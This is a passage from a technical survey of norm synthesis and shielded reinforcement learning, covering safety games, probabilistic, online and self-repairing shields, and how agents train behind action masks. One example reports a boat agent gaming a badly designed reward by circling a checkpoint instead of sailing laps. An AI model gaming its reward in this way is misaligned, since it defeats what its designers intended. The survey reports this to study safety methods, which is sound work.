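The designer could give agent 2 its own battery, which holds at most 19 units, starts full and gains 9 per step. Each ban on agent 2's "go" would use 10 units. The norm can then ban "go" for nine steps in a row, while the level falls from 19 to 10. At the tenth step the norm has to allow "go", and the level returns to 19. Agent 2 therefore gets at least one turn in ten, however high the cost of stopping the ambulance, and the least costly safe norm again has a cost of 10.9. Perelli's battery starts empty,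 which would not work here because the norm could not ban anything at the first step.

Perelli stores the battery level in the game as a binary number and extends the norm's objective to require that the level stay above zero. The worst-case complexity classes again do not change.

Caps can also make an objective impossible to meet. A safe norm has to ban "go" for one of the two agents at every step. If the designer caps the bans on each agent at 40 per cent of steps, the bans cover at most 80 per cent of steps, and both agents can go at once in the rest. The two caps must add up to at least 100 per cent.

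## Other ways to compute the allowed actions: safety games, probabilities and changing rules

A list of sensible bans can still be too weak, because an action that breaks no rule now may lead to a state in which every choice breaks one. Norm synthesis finds such states, but it can take double exponential time or more. If the system has only one learner and the objective is a pure safety property, a designer can find them much faster by solving a safety game.

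### A battery that must never run out

A robot's battery has levels 0 to 4 and must never reach 0. At each step the robot either works, which drains an unpredictable 1 or 2 units, or charges, which adds 1 unit up to the maximum.

| Level | Level after working | Level after charging | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | {charge} |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | 3 | {charge} |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | 4 | {work, charge} |
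| 4 | 3 or 2 | 4 | {work, charge} |

The robot may work only at levels 3 and 4, since at level 2 a single job can empty the battery. Looking one step ahead is enough here, because the robot can charge at any level above 0. A norm with a single norm state that bans "work" at levels 1 and 2 produces the same sets of allowed actions.

Now suppose that every job takes the robot away from the charger, and that driving back drains 1 unit. The same two bans still allow the robot to work at level 3. But if the job drains 2 units, the robot ends up away from the charger at level 1, where both working and driving back bring the level to 0. To stay above 0, the robot can work only at level 4, where a job leaves it at least 2 units, enough to drive back.

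### Solving the game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the allowed actions in five steps.

1. Model the environment coarsely. The model is a finite automaton that reads actions and labels, where a label is the part of the true state that the shield observes, such as the battery level. The model may include events that never happen, but it must not exclude any that can.
2. Turn the rule into a second automaton, which enters an error state at the first violation.
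3. Combine the two automata into a game. Each game state pairs a state of the model with a state of the rule's automaton. One player chooses the agent's actions, and the other chooses what the environment does.
4. Remove the losing states. Start with the error states, then remove every state in which each available action may lead to a removed state. Repeat this until a round removes nothing.
5. In each remaining state, allow every action that leads to another remaining state whatever the environment does.

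For the robot with the distant charger, the first round of the fourth step removes every state at level 0. The second round removes "away from the charger at level 1", and the third removes nothing.

According to the 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues, the removal takes time linear in the size of the game's graph. The graph can be large, because its size is the product of the two automata's sizes. For the hot-water tank, the game has 602 states.

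Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule and always has an allowed action, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield bans an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The allowed set is therefore the largest that is safe for every environment the model covers.

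The crossing had no such largest set, because a norm could prevent crashes by stopping either agent. A safety game restricts only one agent, so two safe sets of actions can always be merged into a larger one. But the game treats agent 2 as part of the environment, and since agent 2 may go at any step, it permanently bans "go" for agent 1. A norm can let agent 1 cross by restricting agent 2 as well.

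Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | no crashes; on one map, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 0.6 and 2 seconds | no violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds | no crashes, whereas the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
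| Seaquest, a submarine video game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | not given | no violations, and about the same score |
| Hot-water tank | never empty or overflowing; three seconds between valve changes | under 1 second | the best policy, reached much sooner |

These models are small, even where the learner's task was large. In Seaquest the learner worked from screen images, while the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board.

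### Allowing a small risk

A safety game treats rare events like common ones. If a job drains 2 units only one time in ten, working at level 2 is safe with probability 0.9, but the game still bans it. In an environment where something can always go wrong, no action counts as safe.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, use an MDP with known probabilities instead of a game. For each action α in a state, they compute val(α), the probability of a violation if the agent takes α and then does everything it can to avoid one. The lowest of these values is optval. The shield's allowed set is

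{α : δ · val(α) ≤ optval}

The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and if δ is 0, it allows all of them. If δ is 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

The paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on how much an action may add to the risk, but the formula compares δ with a ratio of risks. The first robot can charge at level 2 without any risk, so optval is 0 there and the shield blocks "work" for every δ above 0, however small the risk of working. If the safest action had a risk of 0.02, working at a risk of 0.1 would pass for any δ up to 0.2. The advantage of a ratio is that the safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one allowed action.

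The review by Könighofer and colleagues uses an absolute threshold ε instead. An action is safe if the probability of a violation within the next h steps is at most ε, again assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. With ε = 0.1, the robot may work at level 2. If the battery survives, the robot drops to level 1 and charges back to level 2, where the shield lets it work again. The battery survives ten such jobs with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the total risk is about 65 per cent even though each choice respected the threshold.

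The review acknowledges this problem and considers two alternatives. The first is a shield that records the risks the agent has already taken, so that the robot could work at level 2 once and never again. This keeps the total risk at 0.1 but requires memory. Könighofer and colleagues consider such shields hard to compute and rather conservative, because a past risk counts even if nothing went wrong.

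A shield could also assume that the agent will make the worst possible choices later. It would then block even charging, since a robot that afterwards works at every opportunity will empty its battery. Jansen and colleagues warn that such a shield may leave no action available. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim for strict guarantees during training without linear programming, an optimisation technique that limits the size of problems earlier methods can handle.

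Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They recorded how often ghosts made each move in small mazes and used these frequencies to estimate probabilities. They left the dots out of the shield's model because dots affect the score but not safety, which reduced the number of states for the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table shows how often the learner won during 300 training games.

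| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the learner never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. To simplify the computation, they also calculate the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results. This may contribute to the losses, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

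In a second test, a fork-lift truck had to deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding with other trucks. The share of successful runs rose from 16 per cent without a shield to 31 per cent when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and to 71 per cent when it covered eight. Covering more than eight made little difference, so a designer may need a shield only in the most dangerous places.

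Allowing a little risk can also help an agent learn. In an experiment described in the review by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package in wind that pushes it off course with a probability of 5 per cent. The shields had a horizon of 20 steps and allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With no risk allowed, the drone learnt to fly all the way round a building. With either of the other shields, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learnt faster and collected more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

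### Computing only what lies ahead

The Pac-Man shield took hours to compute because it covered every situation in advance, including many that the player would never meet. An online shield examines only situations that the agent could soon reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute such a shield between the agent's decisions.

They tested it on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake crawls through corridors and collects apples. A snake can change course only at a crossing. While the learner's snake is in a corridor, the program builds a small MDP of everything that could happen up to the next crossing and for a fixed number of steps after it. From this it calculates the risk of each exit and blocks exits with the same ratio test as the Pac-Man shield. When the opponent's snake chooses a corridor, the program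 can update the risks, because that choice is no longer uncertain.

Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. At 20 steps the worst case was about three seconds, and close to 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds. The computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the length of the snakes hardly affected it. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, the learner never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won about 96 per cent of its games, compared with 54 per cent for an unshielded learner.

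The method is fast because it looks only a short way ahead, but this also limits its guarantee. If a corridor becomes a dead end only after the last step the program considers, the shield may allow the snake to enter it. The method also needs time between decisions. A factory robot that takes a minute to cross a hall has plenty, but the robot with the battery chooses at every step and may have none.

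### Rules that change while the agent runs

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a rule about where it must not go. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, divide the area the robot can see into a grid of small cells. On their coarsest grid the floor has 400 cells, and each may or may not contain an obstacle. This gives 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of rules, far too many to compute a shield for each in advance.

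Instead, they compute one shield per cell, for the rule that the robot must not enter that cell. When the robot sees several occupied cells, the program combines their shields by first keeping only the actions that all of them allow. It then removes every state with no remaining actions, bans the actions that may lead there, and repeats until nothing changes.

The first robot with the battery shows why the second step is necessary. Suppose a new rule requires the level to stay below 3, to protect the battery. At level 2, the old shield allows only charging and the new one allows only working, so no action is left and level 2 must be removed from the safe levels. At level 1, the only safe action was to charge, which leads to level 2, so level 1 must be removed too. The robot can obey either rule alone but not both. Norms that a designer adds to a system can conflict in the same way, as the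 two traffic lights at the crossing did.

Because an obstacle may also be just out of sight, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible area as forbidden. If the robot moves and no safe shield exists for the new view, it keeps using the old one, which is still valid as long as the obstacles stay where they are. They prove that if a safe shield exists at the start, the robot never hits an obstacle and always has an allowed action.

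Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. In 70 simulated tasks, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch. But the simulated robot chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, so an update that takes seconds would be too slow on a real robot. The robot also sometimes got stuck, which breaks no safety rule but leaves the task unfinished.

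### Numbers and continuous states

The robot's position and heading in that experiment are continuous, so it has infinitely many possible states, but the safety game needs a finite number. Corsi and colleagues therefore group the states into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state. If an action is unsafe anywhere in a cell, the shield bans it in the whole cell.

For example, suppose the battery's charge can be any number between 0 and 4, and a job drains between 1 and 2. The robot can then work safely whenever the charge is above 2. If each cell is 0.8 wide, one cell runs from 1.6 to 2.4. A robot with a charge of 2.3 could work safely, but the shield bans it from working because the same cell includes unsafe charges such as 1.7. With cells half as wide, 2.3 falls in the cell from 2.0 to 2.4, and the shield allows the robot to work.

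A grid can therefore ban safe actions, but it never allows unsafe ones if the model is right. The computation may also find no shield where one exists. A finer grid reduces these errors but takes longer to prepare, as the times of 3 and 19 minutes show. Corsi and colleagues note that no algorithm can fully avoid this trade-off, because the problem is undecidable for nonlinear systems in general.

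In Alshiekh and colleagues' car experiments, the shield used a much coarser description. The car's position and heading were numbers, but the shield received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away, which was enough to prevent crashes.

A designer can also write rules that refer directly to numbers. Ordinary LTL combines statements that are true or false, so "the charge is above 2" has to be a single proposition. In their review, Könighofer and colleagues mention a method by Rodriguez and colleagues that uses LTL modulo theories, an extension whose formulas can contain values other than true and false. Other methods in the review calculate geometric shapes that enclose every state a machine could reach, and they correct any action whose shape touches a forbidden region.

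### Repairing assumptions that prove false

All these shields rely on assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) states these assumptions explicitly, so that a program can check and change them. It uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas state that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system will satisfy certain guarantees. Synthesis for GR(1) takes polynomial time, compared with double exponential time for full LTL.

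One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because a running pump could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action can satisfy both guarantees, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

In the new method, a monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent. A second program then learns a weaker assumption that fits what has just happened. If no shield can meet the guarantees under this assumption, the program weakens the guarantees too. For the mine, it changes the first guarantee so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a shield always exists for the repaired formula and that the agent can continue from its current state.

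The theorem does not prove that the repaired rule is still good enough. If high water and methane persist together, the mine may flood even though every guarantee holds. To rule this out, the designers also had to assume that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for long enough to pump the water out.

In the experiments, agents trained in an environment that met the assumptions and then ran in one that did not. In Seaquest, the oxygen fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level. "Success" in the table means a run satisfied the repaired guarantees.

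| Task | Method | Success in the changed environment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | learner with a fixed shield for both guarantees | 0% | −747 |
| Mine pump | learner with a self-repairing shield | 100% | −765 |
| Mine pump | fixed controller for the repaired rule, no learning | 100% | −1,018 |
| Seaquest | learner with a fixed shield | 0% | 0 |
| Seaquest | learner with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 59 |
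| Seaquest | learner with a shield built for the changed oxygen supply | 100% | 76 |

The self-repairing shield did almost as well as one whose designer knew about the change in advance. However, it can react only after an assumption has failed, which may be too late to prevent damage. Pausing the agent during the repair is harmless in a simulator, but in a real system the water may keep rising. Georgescu and colleagues add that the search for a repair can become slow when the formula is long or repairs are frequent.

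### What the guarantees depend on

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins automatically as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. If the model assumes that each job drains at most 2 units of battery but a job drains 3, a robot that starts that job at level 3 can go flat without violating the guarantee.

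Probabilistic shields also depend on having the right probabilities. If a job drains 2 units one time in five instead of one in ten, the battery survives ten jobs at level 2 with a probability of about 11 per cent, not 35. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by learning the probabilities while the agent runs. But as Georgescu and colleagues point out, methods that learn their model typically offer strong guarantees only once the model is accurate, so protection is weakest at the start, when the agent explores most.

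The labels must also be correct. In Seaquest, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues read the depth and oxygen level from the simulator's internal state, which a real-world robot does not have. Könighofer and colleagues warn in their review that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera system recognises an object correctly.

If the designer knows how large a sensor's error can be, the shield can allow for it. Suppose the battery gauge sometimes reads one level too high. A reading of 3 may then mean level 2, so the first robot is allowed to work only when the gauge reads 4. The review describes the same approach for environments that the agent can only partly observe, where a cautious shield blocks some safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that combines noisy sensor readings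 with the agent's policy to produce a safer policy, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe ones.

### Where the field stands

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues describe shielded reinforcement learning as a young field. Researchers first applied it to computer games and have only recently moved on to robotics and autonomous driving. The best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The open problems they list include obtaining a reliable model, maintaining guarantees when the world changes, and giving probabilistic guarantees that are meaningful over a whole task. The experiments described above all took place in games or simulations.

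The same questions about models and sensors apply to norms. A designer can sometimes combine the two approaches by solving a safety game and writing the result as a norm, as with the battery. Turning a norm into a safety game is harder, because a safety game restricts one agent and cannot express that another agent must remain able to do something. The table compares the methods in their basic forms, without extensions to several learners.

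| Method | Model needed | Kind of guarantee | Memory | Agents restricted | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised Mealy-machine norm | finite model of every agent's actions and their effects | an ATL* objective, which can combine safety on every run with abilities | any finite amount | any number | double exponential or more in the worst case; no measurements |
| Safety game | coarse finite model that excludes nothing possible | no violation, ever | state of the model and of the rule's automaton | one | linear in the size of the game; up to 2 seconds in the tests |
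| Probabilistic shield | MDP with known probabilities | limited risk for each choice, but not for the whole run | none beyond the model's state | one | linear in states, actions and steps ahead; up to 5.5 hours for Pac-Man |
| Online shield | the same kind of MDP, built a piece at a time | the same, for a few steps ahead | none beyond the model's state | one | exponential in steps ahead; under 1 second for 17 steps in Snake |
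| Shield for changing rules | model of the robot's movement and a list of possible rules | no collision if obstacles stay still | the last shield that worked | one | 3 to 19 minutes in advance, then up to a few seconds per step |
| Self-repairing shield | GR(1) formula with explicit assumptions | the guarantees that remain after repair | state of the formula's automaton | one | polynomial for each synthesis, plus the search for a repair |

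## Training and running an agent behind the norm

The agent still has to learn which of the allowed actions to take, however the designer computes them. The bans on other actions apply from the first step of training, before the agent has learned anything. They also change what the agent experiences, so a learning algorithm that doesn't account for them can misestimate the value of the agent's options.

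### The control loop

With one learner and one norm, every time step follows the same order:

1. The program reads the world state π.
2. The norm, in state q, outputs the banned set illegal(q, π), which leaves the agent its allowed set.
3. The agent chooses an action a from the allowed set.
4. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward r and the next world state π′.
5. The norm moves to its next state, q′ = η(q, π).
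6. The agent learns from the step: it was in π and q, took a, received r and reached π′ and q′.

The norm has to change state before the agent learns. Suppose agent 1 at the crossing goes from north to south while the traffic light is in q₁. If the agent learns before the light changes to q₂, it records its new situation as "south, q₁", where it is allowed to go again, although it is in "south, q₂" and has to wait. After training, the program skips the sixth step.

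### Learning on the product state

The agent should base its decisions on the product state, which is the pair (π, q) of world state and norm state. At the crossing, four combinations of positions and two norm states make eight product states, not counting crashes. On these pairs the agent again faces an ordinary MDP. In (π, q) it has the allowed set as its actions, and the probability of moving to (π′, q′) is

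P(π′ | π, q, a) if q′ = η(q, π), and 0 otherwise

The first q is included because the norm may also restrict other agents, which the learner treats as part of its environment. At the crossing, agent 1 can go safely in q₁ only because the light stops agent 2.

The list of allowed actions can substitute for the norm state only in some cases. At the crossing it can, because agent 1 can tell from the list whether it has the turn. But under the norm that permits three support requests a day, the list contains "request" whether the agent has one request left or three. If the agent can see the count, it can learn to save its last request for a serious problem; otherwise, it may use that request on a trivial one.

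Alshiekh and colleagues show that any learning algorithm that converges on standard MDPs also converges behind a shield, because the product of the shield and the environment is a standard MDP. Their argument covers any finite-state shield, so it covers a Mealy-machine norm with a single learner. It requires the agent to see the shield's state, unless the shield needs only one state, as a static norm does. Könighofer and colleagues add that the shield's restrictions must not change over time.

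Varricchione and colleagues prove a related theorem for masks (lists of permitted actions) derived from rules about the past. An agent that learns on the product state can find a policy as good as any that obeys the rules. The number of product states can grow exponentially with the size of the rules, but if the agent describes its state by a list of features, as a neural network does, the number of extra features grows only linearly. For a norm written as a machine, the designer can give the network one extra input per norm state.

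Their rules cannot express every Mealy machine. They can refer to events such as "the valve was open at the previous step", but they cannot express whether the number of steps so far is odd or even. Their theorem therefore does not cover the traffic light unless its colour is one of the features. The argument of Alshiekh and colleagues still covers it.

### Offering allowed actions or replacing forbidden ones

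The loop above uses pre-shielding, in which the agent receives the allowed set and chooses from it. In post-shielding, the agent chooses from all its actions, and the shield replaces a banned choice before it reaches the environment. At the crossing, the replacement is always "noop".

Könighofer and colleagues find pre-shielding simple to add to algorithms that have a version with action masks, such as deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and difficult to add to others. Post-shielding is generally easy to add and also works for a trained agent with a fixed policy. But it can slow exploration, and it can make it harder to link actions to rewards, because the reward may come from a different action than the one the agent chose.

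With pre-shielding, the learner records the action it chose, which the environment also carried out. With post-shielding, the designer has to decide what to record. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four options. The table applies them to agent 1 at the crossing when it chooses "go" in q₂, the shield substitutes "noop", and the reward is 0. The table uses a penalty of 1 as an example.

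| Option | What the agent records | What it learns about "go" in q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | "go", reward 0 | it is as good as waiting |
| Penalty | "go", reward −1 | it is worse than waiting |
| Safe action | "noop", reward 0 | nothing |
| Both | "go", reward −1, and "noop", reward 0 | it is worse than waiting |

Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose (the "safe action" option). This suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions its own policy did not choose. PPO, however, assumes that its data come from its current policy. For such algorithms, Krasowski and colleagues advise against recording the replacement action and prefer the penalty.

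Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first allowed action on the list, or a safe action from outside the list if none is allowed. With a list of three, the agent can make up to four updates in one step, one for each rejected action and one for the action carried out. The convergence argument holds only if the shield always chooses replacements in the same way, or at least with the same probabilities.

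### One update at the crossing

A Q-learner must also exclude banned actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Suppose agent 1 is in the north with the light in q₁. It chooses "go", receives a reward of 1 and arrives in the south with the light in q₂, where "go" is banned. The learning rate α, which sets how far each update moves the estimate, is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The old estimate for "go" in the north is 0. For the next state, the agent has stored a value of 5 for "go" and 0 for "noop".

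The update rule is

new value = old value + α (r + γ · best next value − old value)

| Best next value taken over | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| all actions, including the banned "go" | 0 + 0.5 (1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) | 2.75 |
| allowed actions only | 0 + 0.5 (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | 0.5 |

The value 2.75 depends on a move that the norm will not permit. Krasowski and colleagues therefore take the maximum over only the actions allowed in the next state.

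A neural network can easily assign a value of 5 to a banned action. In "south, q₁" going is worth about 5.3, and the network may carry that estimate over to "south, q₂", which differs in a single input. In a table that starts at 0, a banned action that the agent has never tried looks like the best one if every step carries a penalty, because the true values are then negative. More training does not correct either error, because pre-shielding prevents the agent from trying banned actions.

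Many deep Q-learners store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. They need to store the next norm state with each step to work out which actions were allowed next. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. With pre-shielding that action is always allowed, so SARSA's update does not need to work out which actions were allowed.

### Masking in policy-gradient methods

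A policy-gradient method such as PPO does not choose the action with the highest Q-value. It adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and makes those that turned out better than expected more likely. A neural network typically gives each action a score z, and the probability of the action is proportional to e^z. To mask the banned actions, the program leaves them out:

probability of a = e^(z_a) / (sum of e^(z_b) over all allowed actions b)

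Banned actions get probability 0. If the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the norm bans the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

The update must use the masked probabilities too. PPO compares how likely an action is under the new policy with how likely it was under the old one, so storing the unmasked probability of 0.3 for an action chosen with probability 0.6 makes the comparison wrong. Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón proved that masking gives valid policy gradients for a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) notes that each algorithm needs its own derivation of the correct gradient. It also notes that masking may speed up learning less if most actions remain available.

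Instead of masking forbidden actions, a designer can let the agent try them and penalise it. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify a side effect of this approach in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. When an agent finds an action useless in the states it visits early on, it makes that action less likely there. Because the same network weights serve all states, the action also becomes less likely in states the agent has not reached yet, including the few where the agent needs it.

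They prove a bound for a simplified network whose scores are linear in fixed features. If there are n actions and the agent makes T updates before first reaching the state where action a is valid, the probability of a in that state is at most

e^(−K) / n

Here K is the total push against the action over the T updates. The bound requires that the action is always worse than some valid alternative in the visited states, and that those states share features with the new one. With 43 actions and K = 5, the action's probability is at most about 0.00016, compared with 0.023 at the start.

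Their experiments show the same effect in deep networks. In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing it on staircases fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agent eventually recovered, and the mask made much less difference to final scores than to learning. With the largest network, the unmasked agent scored 43.9, against 45.6 for the masked agent. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, 19.2 against 18.9.

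The same problem could arise with traffic lights. If agent 1 learns from punishment not to go in q₂, it may also become reluctant to go in q₁. A mask avoids this because the update excludes the banned action.

### Experiments with one learner

Alshiekh and colleagues started this line of experiments. Their shields prevented every violation, but how well the agents learned depended on the training set-up. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked choices found the best path, while the other shielded agents settled on worse ones. On the 9 × 9 grid with bombs, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, although an ordinary unshielded agent did.

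The self-driving car moved 3 pixels per step in an area of 480 × 480 pixels and turned by at most 7.5 degrees. A deep Q-network received the car's position and heading and chose among eight directions. The network learnt faster with a shield. In the water tank, the shield sped up both Q-learning and SARSA, although both reached the best policy without it.

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement by a random safe action, and projection, which picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after training had converged.

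Replacement led to the highest average reward on the quadrotor. Adding a penalty for each blocked choice raised that average further, above that of the unprotected agents. But recording the replacement action made agents trained with replacement perform worse.

This does not mean that post-shielding is better for norms, because part of the test used continuous actions. For those, Krasowski and colleagues' masking method works only if the allowed set is a box centred in the set of all actions. A norm bans actions from a finite list, where they find masking effective and easy to implement.

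Their result on penalties also differs from that of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose penalised agents found worse paths. In principle, a penalty for blocked choices does not change which allowed policy is best, because that policy never incurs it. The penalty may instead affect how the agent explores, and its effect would then vary with the task and the algorithm. A designer who uses post-shielding should try training both with and without the penalty.

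Neither Alechina and colleagues nor *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* reports any learning experiments. The closest work is by Varricchione and colleagues, a team that includes Alechina, Logan and Perelli, who wrote the latter paper. The masks in this work have finite memory, so each could be written as a Mealy machine, but the team wrote the rules by hand instead of synthesising them. How well agents learn behind a synthesised norm is still an open question.

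In one of two tests, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid serves drinks and snacks to four guests. It must not serve alcohol to children or give anyone a second drink or a second snack. The robot cannot tell children from adults and does not remember whom it has served, but the mask has this information. With the mask, the robot never broke the rules. A comparison robot without the mask received extra rewards for obeying the rules and broke them a median of 164.5 times. The masked robot also earned more reward and learnt to complete all four deliveries sooner.

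In the other test, a boat should sail clockwise laps past four checkpoints. The reward is −1 for each step and +3 for reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so the boat can gain 1 every two steps by moving on and off the same checkpoint. An ordinary Q-learner did this and made no net progress. The mask allows each direction of movement only after certain checkpoints. For example, the boat may move west only if it last passed the southern or eastern one. The norm's state therefore only has to record the last checkpoint. With the mask, the boat learnt to sail laps correctly. The norm in this example corrects a badly designed reward rather than preventing danger.

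All these shields receive correct information about the world. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) studies agents that must learn to recognise the facts their rules depend on. In one task, the agent sees a Sudoku board as an image of handwritten digits and may enter a number only if the row and column do not already contain it. The designer writes the rules in logic, and a neural network learns to recognise which facts are true. A structure compiled from the rules excludes impossible combinations of facts, such as two numbers in one cell. The program then takes the most probable remaining combination and masks every action whose condition is false in it.

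Han and colleagues tested this on 16 puzzle tasks. Their agent broke a rule in 0.1 to 6.1 per cent of episodes, depending on the task, while ordinary PPO did so in more than 98 per cent of episodes on 14 of the tasks. But the network learns what to mask from steps that did or did not break a rule, so some violations have to occur before it can learn to prevent them. It also made more mistakes early in training. A learnt mask like this can reduce violations but cannot rule them out, and it is better suited to a simulator than to a real crossing.

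### Removing the shield after training

An agent can behave perfectly behind a shield without learning the norm, depending on what it records during training. With post-shielding and the naive option, a blocked "go" by agent 1 receives the reward for waiting. In q₂, "go" and "noop" then lead to the same next state with the same reward, so both converge to a value of about 4.7 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. This is harmless behind the shield, but without the shield the agent will choose "go" about half the time when it is agent 2's turn.

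With a penalty of 1 for each blocked choice, the value of "go" in q₂ falls to about 3.7, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action waits. Alshiekh and colleagues warn, however, that a penalty does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. Whichever reward they use, they keep the shield in place after training. At the crossing, removing the norm would also lift the restrictions on agent 2, so even q₁ would no longer be safe for agent 1.

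Pre-shielded agents can do even worse, because they never try a banned action. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this effect in Craftax by removing the correct mask after training. The table shows average scores with their largest network.

| Training | Score with the correct mask | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | not applicable | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask, plus learning to predict it | 48.8 | 43.2 |

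The collapse also occurred with their two smaller networks. They attribute it to the network's internal representation. Because the mask determines which actions are valid, the network never has to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it is not.

Their remedy is to add an output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid, and to train these outputs alongside the policy. Prediction errors are weighted more heavily if they would change the agent's behaviour. After training, the predictions can replace the mask, which is useful if a simulator can compute the mask but a real robot cannot.

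The predictor was right in about 99 per cent of cases, which is enough for a good score in a game but not enough to replace a norm that must never fail. If the norm's sensors stop working during operation, the agent should switch to a reserved safe action rather than rely on its own guess about the norm.

### Changing the norm without starting again

A designer can replace a trained agent's norm at any time. The new bans take effect at once because they do not depend on what the agent has learnt. But the agent's policy may no longer be good, and the convergence argument assumes fixed restrictions, so it applies anew only from the time of the change.

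The new machine needs the right starting state. Suppose the daily limit on support requests drops from three to two at noon. If the new norm starts with a count of zero, an agent that has already made three requests can make two more. To avoid this, the designer can run the new machine on the world states logged since midnight, or wait until midnight to switch.

How much the agent has to relearn depends on how the norm changes. If the new norm only adds bans on the agent's actions, and everyone else behaves as before, the best achievable return cannot rise, because every policy that is now allowed was also allowed before. The old Q-values, if accurate, are therefore upper limits on the new ones and a reasonable starting point for further training. The agent may overrate some actions at first, but it will correct this by trying them.

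Lifting a ban is harder because a masked agent has no experience of the newly allowed action in the states where it was banned, and its network may give the action any score. The agent needs to explore the action, preferably in a simulator, before that score is informative.

Old experience can also help if the new norm has different states. The designer knows how the machine moves between its states, so the program can relabel a stored step as if the norm had been in another state. For example, raising the limit from three requests to five gives the norm six states instead of four, and a stored step in which the agent waited can then serve as training data for all six. This works only if the norm state did not affect what happened in the step. At the crossing it does have an effect, because the light controls whether agent 2 may go, so relabelling a safe crossing in q₁ as one in q₂ would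 teach agent 1 something false.

If the designer expects to switch regularly between a few norms, such as one for day and one for night, they can include the current norm's name in the agent's state during training. The restrictions are then a fixed function of what the agent observes, as the convergence argument requires.

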